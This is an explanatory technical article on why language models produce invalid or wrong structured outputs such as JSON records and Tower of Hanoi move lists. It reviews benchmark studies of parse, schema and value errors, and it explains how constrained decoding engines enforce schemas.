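# How language models fail when they produce structured or recursive outputs directly, and the case for hybrid designs

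## What are end-to-end use, well-defined outputs and recursive tasks?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Much of what people ask it for is prose, where a slightly odd word does little harm. But people also ask for output that another program will use, such as a database record, a piece of code, a timetable, or the full list of moves that solves a puzzle. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, count extracting structured records from invoices, medical files and other documents among the most common uses of these models. A stray comma that a human reader would overlook can make the receiving program reject the whole record, yet the program accepts a wrong number if it is in the right place.

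In end-to-end use, the model writes the final answer, and no program computes or checks any part of it. In a hybrid design, the model handles the language, and a conventional program does or checks the exact computation. Which works better depends on the task and the model.

### Generating text one token at a time

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Most English words are a single token, but the twelve words of a German title by Einstein are split into 27 tokens.

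Their example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. If it picks "all", the model runs again on the longer text and now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Left-to-right models like this one are the most common kind of language model today, and they generate all their text through this loop.

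No step in the loop checks the output against a set of permitted outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a curly brace, which has a fixed role in many data formats. By default, the model can produce one anywhere, even where it would make the record invalid.

Developers can train a model by rewarding responses that meet a formal requirement, such as a particular file format, a length limit or the presence of certain keywords, because a program can check these automatically. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, this kind of reward depends only on the form of the response, not on whether it is correct. Enough training may make a misplaced brace very unlikely, but ruling it out requires an extra mechanism, such as constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format.

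### Well-defined outputs and three layers of failure

An output is well-defined if a program can decide whether it is admissible. Often the program can also decide whether it is correct. A program can check both for a sorted list of numbers, but neither for a letter of condolence. Many requests are mixed. If someone asks for an essay on aluminium cans with more than thirty sentences and the word "waste" in it, a program can count the sentences and find the word, but it cannot check the essay's quality in the same way.

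The commonest example in this field is JSON, a text format that writes a record as named fields inside curly braces. A schema is a separate, machine-readable statement of which fields a record must contain and what type of value each may hold. In one of the tasks that Singh and colleagues built, the model receives two encyclopedia paragraphs, from which it can learn that the film director Hal Ashby was American and that Ciro Ippolito is Italian. The question is whether the two men have the same nationality. In a cut-down version of that task, the schema might require two text fields, `ashby` and `ippolito`, and a third field, `same_nationality`, that can hold only `true` or `false`. The right answer is then:

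```
{"ashby": "American", "ippolito": "Italian", "same_nationality": false}
```

A model can miss it in three quite different ways.

| Output | What is wrong | Name of the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"ashby": "American", "ippolito": "Italian", "same_nationality": false,}` | JSON does not allow a comma before the closing brace, so a standard parser cannot read the record | Parse failure |
| `{"ashby": "American", "ippolito": "Italian", "same_nationality": "no"}` | The record is readable, but the last field holds text where the schema allows only `true` or `false` | Schema violation |
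| `{"ashby": "American", "ippolito": "Italian", "same_nationality": true}` | The record satisfies every format rule, and the answer is wrong | Value error |

The order of the checks matters because a program cannot inspect the fields of a record it cannot read. The scoring program of Singh and colleagues first tests whether the response parses, then whether it fits the schema. A response that fails either test gets zero for content, however good the content looks to a human. If it passes both, the program compares the values, field by field, with a reference answer.

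Value errors are harder to detect than syntax or schema errors. A parser needs only the output, and a schema validator needs only the output and the schema, so any developer can run both on every response. Catching a value error requires the right answer or a way to compute it. Singh and colleagues describe a record that lists a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source text supports only "country music artist". The record passes every validator, and the error reaches whatever system uses the record. Their scoring also gives a model no credit for a field if it writes "United States" where the reference answer has "American", so some of the value errors a benchmark counts are answers a human would accept.

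For other outputs, a program can check the content without having the answer in advance. Puzzles are a clear example, because a short program can play the proposed moves and test whether they solve the puzzle.

### Recursion and the Tower of Hanoi

A recursive task is one that a solver handles by reducing it to smaller instances of the same task until it reaches a base case, an instance simple enough to solve directly. For example, 5! is 5 times 4!, 4! is 4 times 3!, and so on down to the base case, 1!, which is 1. Erickson (2017), in *Recursion*, requires that the reductions end in a base case, because otherwise the procedure runs forever.

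The Tower of Hanoi, which the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published in 1883, is a standard classroom example, and Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used it to test language models. The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. At the start all the disks sit on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The player has to bring the whole stack to the third peg under these rules:

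- Move one disk at a time.
- Take only the top disk of a peg.
- Never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The trick is to think about the largest disk and ignore the rest. It cannot move while anything lies on top of it, and it cannot land on a peg that holds a smaller disk. So the other *n* − 1 disks must first go to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the others follow and settle on top of it. Moving those *n* − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. In pseudocode:

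```
move_tower(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n = 0: return
    move_tower(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    move disk n from start to goal
    move_tower(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The base case is a tower of zero disks, which needs no moves. For three disks, the procedure produces seven moves. The pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and disk 1 is the smallest. The "pegs afterwards" column lists each peg's disks from bottom to top.

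| Move | Disk | From → to | Pegs 0 / 1 / 2 afterwards | Unfinished calls during the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 → 2 | 3 2 / – / 1 | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 0→1; 1 disk 0→2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 → 1 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 0→1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 → 1 | 3 / 2 1 / – | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 0→1; 1 disk 2→1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 → 2 | – / 2 1 / 3 | 3 disks 0→2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 1→2; 1 disk 1→0 |
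| 6 | 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 / – / 3 2 | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 1→2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 → 2 | – / – / 3 2 1 | 3 disks 0→2; 2 disks 1→2; 1 disk 0→2 |

The last column shows the call stack. Each time the procedure calls itself, the computer suspends the current call. According to Sedgewick and Wayne's Princeton lecture slides on recursion, it saves the values of the local variables and the place in the code where the call occurred, runs the new call to its end, and then restores what it saved. During move 1, for instance, the stack holds two suspended calls. One is a three-disk job that still has to move disk 3 and then move two disks on top of it. The other is a two-disk job that still has to move disk 2 and then put disk 1 back on it. If the computer lost either entry, it could not complete the moves that follow move 1.

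The number of moves follows from the procedure. Write T(*n*) for the number of moves with *n* disks. Zero disks take no moves, so T(0) = 0. A larger tower takes two transfers of *n* − 1 disks and one move of the largest disk:

T(*n*) = 2T(*n* − 1) + 1

The first values are 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, each one short of a power of two, which suggests T(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. This can be proved by induction, since if T(*n* − 1) = 2^(*n* − 1) − 1, then T(*n*) = 2(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1. No method takes fewer moves, because any solution has to move the smaller disks off the largest one, move the largest at least once and then move the smaller disks back onto it.

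Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Erickson estimates that the 64 disks in the puzzle's legend would take about 585 billion years at one move per second. The pseudocode stays the same length, and the stack grows by only one entry per disk. Because such a short procedure produces such a long output, the puzzle is useful for separating the ability to find a procedure from execution, the ability to carry out the steps of a known procedure.

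The answer is also a well-defined output. Shojaee and colleagues ask for a list of moves, each a triple of disk, starting peg and destination peg, so the three-disk solution begins `[[1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], ...`. Their simulator checks that both pegs exist, that the starting peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top and that it does not land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compares the position with the goal. All three layers of failure can occur here. A missing bracket is a parse failure. A move to peg 3 is a schema violation if the schema limits the pegs to 0, 1 and 2. A well-formed move that puts disk 3 on disk 1 is a value error, and one such error makes the whole solution wrong.

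The puzzle is recursive, but a solver does not have to use recursion. Sedgewick and Wayne give a rule that needs no stack: every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg in the same circular direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone. In the table, disk 1 goes from peg 0 to 2, to 1, to 0 and to 2 again. Following this rule requires knowing only the current position, the direction and whether the smallest disk moves next. So a model's failure on a tall tower does not by itself show that recursion was the difficulty, because the model may have lost track of a position in a very long list.

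A model in end-to-end use has no separate place to store the stack or the positions of the disks. It produces each token from the text so far, so at move 500 it has to recover whatever it needs from the prompt, the previous 499 moves and any notes it has written.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Those notes are called a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that large models would produce it if the prompt contained a few worked examples. The paper's explanation for the benefit is that a problem with more steps gets more text, and so more computation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an early gain from 16% to 47% correct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps each. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math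 Word Problems* (2021) had already found that a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the final answer with no steps in between. Those models are long obsolete, and developers now train models to write such chains by default. A reasoning model is one trained to use them at length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the reward used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open example from 2025. One part of the reward was for a correct answer, which a program could verify by matching the answer or running code, and the other was for keeping to the required format. A reasoning model that works through a puzzle in its own text is still an example of end-to-end use, however long the text, because the model does all of the computing itself.

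### The simplest hybrid

A hybrid design hands some of that computing to a conventional program, in the simplest case a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark each calculation in a solution, as in `<<4*2=8>>`. When a model began such a mark at test time, a calculator filled in the result instead of the model. The calculator guarantees that 4 × 2 comes out as 8, but the model still has to choose the right numbers to multiply.

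## In what ways do models miss a required format, and is the content right when they meet it?

The faulty nationality records above are invented, but Verma (2026) examined real failures in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, collecting 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and sorting the failures by cause. Verma is an independent researcher with no financial ties to either company, which matters because several other studies in this area come from firms that sell extraction software.

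Verma studied a common way to build software on these models. The program puts the schema in the prompt as text, and a validator checks the model's reply. If the check fails, the program sends the error message back to the model and asks again. Nothing in this setup forces the model to follow the schema. Verma did not test constrained decoding, so the results don't show how many of these failures it would have prevented.

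### What the models had to produce

The questions came from HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. Each run took one question through three steps. The model first listed the people, places and organisations in the question and gave each a short identifier, such as `manchester_united`. It then wrote down facts about them, and finally gave an answer and a confidence level.

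Every step had its own schema, with rules like those a working developer would write. An identifier had to be 3 to 31 characters long, start with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. An answer could be at most 400 characters long. An entity's type had to come from a fixed list. The prompt also told the model to return only the JSON, without code fences, prose or explanation. When a reply failed, the model got up to three more tries at that step. Verma counts each reply to a step, including each retry, as one "attempt".

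Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. In the table below, the street address, the 480-character fact and the empty reply come from Verma's data. The other examples only illustrate the definitions.

| Failure | Example | Number | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code fence around the JSON | Three backticks and the word "json" before the opening brace | 681 | 60.5% |
| Field too long or too short | A fact of 480 characters where the limit is 400 | 263 | 23.4% |
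| Pattern mismatch | `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema instead of an instance | `{"properties": {"ashby": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["ashby"]}` instead of `{"ashby": "American"}` | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | "Here is the record you asked for:" | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value outside the allowed list | `"company"` where the list has `"organization"` | 8 | 0.7% |
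| Nothing to parse | An empty reply | 1 | 0.1% |

Code fences come from Markdown, a simple markup language that chat programs use to format text. Three backticks mark the start and end of a block of code, which a chat window displays in a box. A JSON parser stops at the first backtick, so the most common failure, adding code fences that the prompt explicitly forbade, makes the output impossible to parse.

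The street address error is more understandable. A GPT-5.6 model had to make an identifier for an entity whose name was an address, and `888_7th_avenue` is the natural rendering. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task included no instruction to choose it over any other legal name.

In 38 cases, a model returned the schema itself instead of data that follows it. The schema is also written in JSON, so the prompt contains a well-formed example of the wrong output. These replies parse but lack the required fields, so they count as schema violations. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accounts for 29 of the cases, and the GPT-5.6 models never did this.

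The models never broke one kind of rule, which tied two fields together. For example, `entity_count` had to equal the number of entities in the list. Verma found no violations among the 2,875 replies that got far enough for the validator to check these rules. The lists had at most eight entries, so this is little evidence of how well the models count long ones.

### Similar failure rates with different causes

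The models differ a great deal, both in how often they fail and in how.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Commonest failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Schema instead of an instance |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Field length |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Pattern mismatch |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Pattern mismatch |
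| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Field length |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Pattern mismatch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Pattern mismatch |

The overall failure rate is 28.2%, but it falls to 9.3% without Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. At the low end, Sol's 3.5% comes from nine failures in 255 attempts, so the order of the last four rows means little.

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, in the middle of the table, fail at about the same rate, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each. Newer models also don't always produce cleaner output. Sonnet 4.6 never put a code fence around its JSON in 502 attempts, while its successor, Sonnet 5, did so in 61% of its failures.

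Some of these failures result as much from the schema as from the model. Most of Sonnet 4.6's failures were fields that ran slightly over the length limit, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. When Verma rechecked the same 178 replies with higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. A limit may exist for a good reason, though, such as the width of a database column.

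Verma also relaxed the identifier rule so that a name could start with a digit. Two GPT-5.6 models had produced four identifiers with a leading digit under the old rule, and these errors disappeared. The same pattern also limited names to 31 characters, and errors from longer names remained (four before, ten after). The counts are tiny and the two sets of replies are not matched, but they show why the label "pattern mismatch" is not enough to identify what needs fixing.

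### What the code fences hid

A program can remove a fence by deleting the backticks before it parses the reply. Verma did this to all 681 fenced replies, and only 327 (48.0%) then passed. The other 354 broke another rule as well: 327 had a field of the wrong length, 26 had a pattern mismatch and one lacked a required field.

Because the parser runs first, the log for a fenced reply records only a parse error, even when the answer inside the fence is also too long. Only four of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies had a further violation, so deleting the fence fixes the other 37. For Haiku 4.5, 350 of 640 had one, so deleting the fence fixes less than half.

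Hidden violations can also distort a comparison between prompts. Verma gave Haiku 4.5 a prompt with an example of a correct reply and an example of a fenced one. Fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, while recorded failures on field length rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. The recorded failures rose because fewer over-long fields were hidden by fences. When the length violations inside fenced replies are also counted, the rates are 37.8% and 36.9%. Verma ran the two prompts at different times and on different numbers of questions, so the experiment cannot settle which prompt is better, but it still shows that the count of length failures depends on whether fenced replies are checked.

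### What the retries repaired

Although failed attempts are common, 948 of the 973 runs got through all three steps, because most models correct their output when the program sends back an error. Seven of the nine models completed every run.

Haiku 4.5 shows the process most clearly. All 475 of its first attempts failed, each with a code fence. After the first error message, 240 of the second attempts were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no attempt had a fence, and every failure was a field of the wrong length. Haiku eventually repaired 451 of the 475.

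The other 24 used up all four attempts and ended their runs. In all 24, the same field was already too long in the first reply, inside the fence. But the error message for a fenced reply covered only the JSON syntax, so in 23 of the 24 cases the model was told about the length just once, before its last attempt. The prompt had included the limit from the start, along with the rest of the schema. Verma suggests deleting the fence first and building the error message from what remains, so that the model would be told about the length problem right after its first reply. This is sensible, but Verma did not test it.

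In the only other run that failed, GPT-4o mini kept breaking an identifier rule that the prompt had never stated, even though each error message gave the required pattern. Telling a model which rule it broke therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fix the error. The study also doesn't show how much the error messages helped, because it didn't test retries without them.

Retries also make runs slower and more expensive. A run needs at least three attempts, one per step. GPT-5.6 Sol used 3.11 attempts per completed run, and Haiku 4.5 used 9.36.

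### How often valid records have wrong values

A completed run in Verma's study is one whose replies pass the validator. The answer may still be false, and Verma did not check. For that one needs reference answers, such as those in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, published in April 2026. Its main measure is value accuracy:

value accuracy = (reference values that the response reproduces exactly, in the same place) / (all reference values)

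The nationality record from the previous section has three values. A response that gets both nationalities right but writes `true` instead of `false` has a value accuracy of 2/3.

Singh and colleagues scored 21 models on material from three kinds of source. Their averages give more weight to records with complicated schemas.

| Source | Records | Best value accuracy | Share of that model's responses that fit the schema |
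| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text (Wikipedia passages) | 5,000 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 97.2% |
| Images (scanned and printed documents) | 209 | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 99.5% |
| Audio (meetings) | 115 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 86.0% |

On text, the median model fitted the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 99.97% of the time, yet it got every value right in only about half of its records. For the models in the table, the gap between schema compliance and value accuracy grows from 14 percentage points on text to 32 on images and 62 on meetings. Most models also broke the schema more often on meetings, where compliance ranged from 53.9% to 99.1% across models. But bad formatting does not explain the low scores on meetings, since Qwen3-30B tied for the highest compliance there, at 99.1%, with a value accuracy of only 19.7%.

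The names of the sources are somewhat misleading, because every model received only text. Singh and colleagues replaced images with a transcript of the document's page and audio with a human transcript of the meeting, so that they could measure extraction separately from image and speech recognition. The low audio score therefore reflects difficulty finding information in a long, rambling conversation. The meeting transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, against about 900 for the Wikipedia passages, and many of the questions are about decisions and tasks that people phrased loosely.

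### How far to trust the value scores

Some of the errors are factual mistakes. In one meeting, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model wrote "25 to 35". Others are only differences in wording, such as "First of December" for "December 1st". Singh and colleagues also report a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for shared words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46.4% on the meetings by that measure, about twice its value accuracy.

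Two more rules lower the scores. List items are scored by position, so a model that finds all the right items but puts them in a different order loses credit for every item that moved. This is fair for the lines of a receipt but harsh for an unordered set of names. On text, the whole record also scores zero if the overlap between its fields and those in the reference has an F1 score below 0.95. F1 combines the share of produced fields that belong in the record with the share of expected fields that are present. If a record has six values and the model leaves out one item of a list, the first share is 1, the second is 5/6, and F1 is 0.91, so the record scores zero even if the other five values are correct. The best model, which scores 83.0%, therefore probably gets fewer than 17% of values wrong, though nobody can calculate the exact share from the published averages.

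Singh and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, arguing that the answers are already in the text and that companies usually run extraction this way. The results therefore do not show how the same models would perform with a chain of thought. The reference answers also contain mistakes, in about 3% of the text records by the team's estimate. The team has a commercial interest, since its members write from addresses at interfaze.ai and a model called Interfaze-Beta is sixth in their overall ranking.

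The direction of the result still holds, because other groups found the same pattern with different scoring. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 short emails, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields, with partial credit for near misses, but 0.52 on whole records. GPT-4o made at least one error on 473 of the 995 emails. It never left out a required field, but 96% of the faulty records contained a wrong value.

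Small error rates per field become large error rates per record, which helps explain the difference between the two scores. If a record has eight fields and each has an independent 92% chance of being right, the whole record is right only about half the time (0.92^8 ≈ 0.51). Some of the errors are again differences in wording, since one of the tasks asks for a free-text description of a computer fault and any departure from the reference text makes the whole record count as wrong. These models are also old by now. When Tenckhoff and colleagues made the software enforce the schema as well, outright failures across the open models fell from 1,597 to 18, but the number of entirely correct records did not rise.

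### Newer models on real web pages

The most direct measurement of wrong values comes from a manual check in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026). The small model GPT-5-nano had filled in a record for each of 100 web pages, and every record fitted its schema because the researchers had discarded those that did not. Three of the authors checked each value against the page. They edited 77 of the 100 records and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). Some of the changed values were loose rather than false, because the checkers had to replace paraphrases with the page's own words.

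Brach and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Terra on the same 100 pages. All its records fitted the schema, and they included almost exactly the right fields (an F1 score of 0.986). Its value score was 0.595, which is an average similarity, not the share of values that were correct. The score compares text fields by their shared word sequences, a method that works badly on strings of one to five words, the length of most names and prices. The reference answers also began as GPT-5-nano's drafts, which favours that model's choices. The score therefore supports only the modest conclusion that records which fit the schema perfectly still differ from the checked answers in many places.

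The newest models nearly always follow ordinary schemas. Over 2,761 pages, 98.8% of GPT-5.6 Terra's records and 98.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's fitted the schema. Both models ran in their vendors' structured-output modes with the strict setting off, whereas Verma's test used prompts alone. GPT-5.6's rate falls from 99.6% for the simplest schemas to 84.4% for the 32 most complex.

Even so, models have improved a lot since 2025. Brach and colleagues took their main dataset from the records of people who used a web-scraping library between April and September 2025, mostly with GPT-4o mini. In that data, validity dropped from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting. In a later test, 98.0% of GPT-5.6's output was valid on schemas that deep. The comparison is rough because the later test left out the longest pages and schemas. Most of Brach's team work for the company behind the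 library, which also paid for their study.

### Large schemas and long lists

Very long outputs are another matter. Two unrelated benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, tested them in 2026.

In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested six models from late 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 PDF documents with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Only 107 of the 210 attempts produced a valid record. The paper's headline result is that the models got 4.6% of fields right. This figure is low partly because no model produced a valid record for any of the seven company financial reports, which use the 369-field schema and make up 84% of all the fields counted. Without those reports, the models got 28.0% of fields right. Within valid records they got 72.9% right, but the valid records are mostly the easy ones.

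The 103 failures also had several causes. In 41 cases the model returned nothing usable. In 31 it left a comma before a closing brace, the same fault as in the first line of the nationality table, and 20 of those were in the financial reports. Nine records broke off in the middle. In the other 22 cases the vendor's system rejected the document as too long, so these were not model errors. Turning on the vendors' structured-output modes lowered validity from 51% to 37%, partly because the vendors' systems rejected some of the schemas.

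The length of the document seems to matter much less than the length of the answer. Credit agreements averaged 137 pages, but their records had only 13 fields, and the four models that could open the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right. Research papers were a third as long and their records had 16 fields, but one field was the list of references, so a full record ran to about 25,000 tokens. Only 39% of these records were valid.

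*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 370 business documents in June and July 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash, answering in a single reply, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9% on those over fifty, and 1.5% on tables of more than a thousand rows. The models mostly failed by stopping early and leaving out the remaining rows, rather than by misreading the document. This error is hard to catch because a schema rarely specifies how many rows the document contains, so a list missing most of its entries can still be a valid record.

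The single-reply systems in this test were small or cheap models, so it doesn't show how well a top model would do in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues ran the stronger models only as coding agents, which can open the file, write a program to read it, check the result and try again. On the long documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% this way and GPT-5.5 scored 78.9%. The agents cost 16 to 28 cents per page, while the single replies cost a cent or less. An agent that writes a program to read a table is no longer being used end to end, so its lead over the single replies reflects both a stronger model and a hybrid design. The best score overall came from a product of LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark.

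## What does constrained decoding guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In Verma's test, nothing stopped a model from writing a backtick where the record should have begun. Constrained decoding makes that impossible.

### From a schema to a mask

The software that blocks the forbidden tokens, usually called an engine, first compiles the schema into an automaton, a simple machine with a set of states. Each state stands for a position in the format and fixes which characters may come next. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that then produces the output:

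1. The engine moves the automaton to the state that matches the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks every token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or forbidden in that state.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token.
4. The engine sets the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one again. This scaling is called renormalization.
5. The engine picks a token from what is left and appends it. The loop ends when it picks the end marker, which the mask allows only once the record is complete.

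Suppose a model has written the nationality record as far as `"same_nationality": `. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark (the start of `"no"`), 0.3 to `false`, 0.1 to `true` and 0.1 to everything else. The schema allows only `true` and `false`, so the mask leaves a total of 0.4. After renormalization, `false` has 0.75 and `true` has 0.25. The mask prevents the schema violation, but it makes a value error more likely by raising the probability of the wrong answer, `true`, from 0.1 to 0.25.

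Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as a formula. For an allowed token *t*,

P_masked(*t* | text so far) = P(*t* | text so far) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, here 0.4. A forbidden token gets zero.

Constrained decoding does not change the model. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that the method works with any left-to-right model and any way of picking tokens, as long as the engine has access to the probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Commercial services did not provide these probabilities to customers at the time, so the method worked only with models that people ran themselves.

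The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens of several characters each. A token made of a quotation mark and the letter "a" could close a text field and then add a letter right after it, which JSON forbids. The engine therefore has to test whole tokens. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports that the Qwen3.5 models have 248,320 tokens.

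This testing takes time, but the format can also save time. After one field ends, the schema often determines the next field name exactly, so an engine can write it without running the model. In Asadulaev's tests on a small Qwen model, the engine wrote 31% of the output this way. Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance, an open-source engine that uses the same method, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model.

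### Why nested formats need a stack

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and no other memory, which is enough for a flat record like the nationality example. One state might mean "inside the first name" and another "after the colon of the third field", and the current state alone determines what may follow.

Nested formats are harder. After five opening brackets the output needs five closing ones, and after six it needs six, so the machine must be in a different state in each case. If the format sets no limit on depth, no fixed number of states is enough. A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, which can grow as the nesting gets deeper.

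OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, gives an example of such a format, in which a web page is an element with a type, a label and a list of `children`, each an element of the same kind. Asadulaev's engine handles schemas like this much as a computer handles the calls of `move_tower`, with one stack entry for each open element.

A finite-state machine can handle recursion to a fixed depth if the engine writes out a separate copy of the rules for each level. The library outlines-core, which Asadulaev used for flat schemas, copies the rules for three levels and then silently drops the recursive field. The resulting records are valid, so a developer may not notice that they can never be more than three levels deep.

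Outlines and XGrammar, two widely used open-source engines, compute token masks differently. Outlines turns the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that a finite-state machine can recognise, and prepares a table of the allowed tokens for every state. Looking up a mask is then quick, but the table is slow to build and large. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues measured typical preparation times of 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema. Asadulaev gives the size of such a table as 77 megabytes for a schema with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for one with 1,970.

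XGrammar accepts context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves, so it needs a stack to track nesting. Most tokens are valid or invalid regardless of what is on the stack. For example, an ordinary letter is allowed inside a text field at any depth. XGrammar checks these tokens in advance, and during generation it checks only the rest against the stack, such as a token that consists of several closing brackets.

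### What the vendors promise

OpenAI promises in its guide that a response will always follow the developer's schema unless the model refuses the request for safety reasons or the response breaks off at the token limit. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON, but not that the JSON will follow the schema.

Anthropic introduced a similar mode in November 2025 and made it generally available the following February (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). According to the developer guide, *Structured outputs*, the mode uses constrained decoding, and developers will need no retries for schema violations. The mode would have prevented the code fences that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the supported models, put around every first attempt in Verma's test.

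Both companies support only part of the JSON Schema language. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, the Claude mode does not support limits on numbers or on the length of text. In Verma's test, more than half of the failed replies had fields of the wrong length, including fields inside code fences, and most of these replies came from Haiku 4.5. The mode would have removed the fences but would not have enforced the length limits, so a developer whose schema sets them still needs a validator.

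Google's documentation for its Gemini models warns that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. In the forum post *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer quotes this warning and complains that it gives no threshold, so people have to find the limit by trial and error.

### How much of a schema the engines enforce

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects, and ran six engines on them in January 2025. They distinguish between schemas that an engine accepts without an error and schemas for which its output also passes a validator. The table gives both shares for three of their collections. "Medium" schemas have 30 to 100 fields, and "hard" ones have 100 to 500.

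| Engine | Function calls: accepted / valid | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (model alone) | 100% / 90% | 100% / 38% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

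The open-source engines all ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI's engine ran OpenAI's own model, so its row is not directly comparable. Still, the two columns show different policies. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the harder schemas and nearly always produced valid output for the ones it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more schemas but failed to produce valid output for them more often. Outlines failed mainly by timing out, since Geng and colleagues stopped any run that took more than 40 seconds to prepare or 40 seconds to generate.

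A valid output doesn't prove that the engine enforced the schema, since the model may have followed the rules unaided. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which supplies valid and invalid records for each of 45 features of the language. An engine that blocks a valid record is over-constrained, and one that lets an invalid record through is under-constrained. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record for 38 of the 45 features, and Guidance for only one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema for 25 features, compared with three for XGrammar. A compile error is the better failure for a developer because it shows up at once, whereas an under-constrained engine runs normally until the model breaks a rule that the engine doesn't enforce.

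Guidance performed best in most of these comparisons, but its own developers helped create the benchmark. The benchmark is published on the Guidance project's GitHub account, and one of its authors, Michał Moskal, is also the lead author of llguidance, an engine from the same project. All the figures are nearly two years old, and the engines have changed since.

### Rules that connect two fields

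Some rules can't be expressed in the schema language. For example, JSON Schema has no keyword for Verma's rule about `entity_count`, so the validator checked it with separate code. The nationality record has a similar rule that `same_nationality` should be `true` exactly when the other two fields agree.

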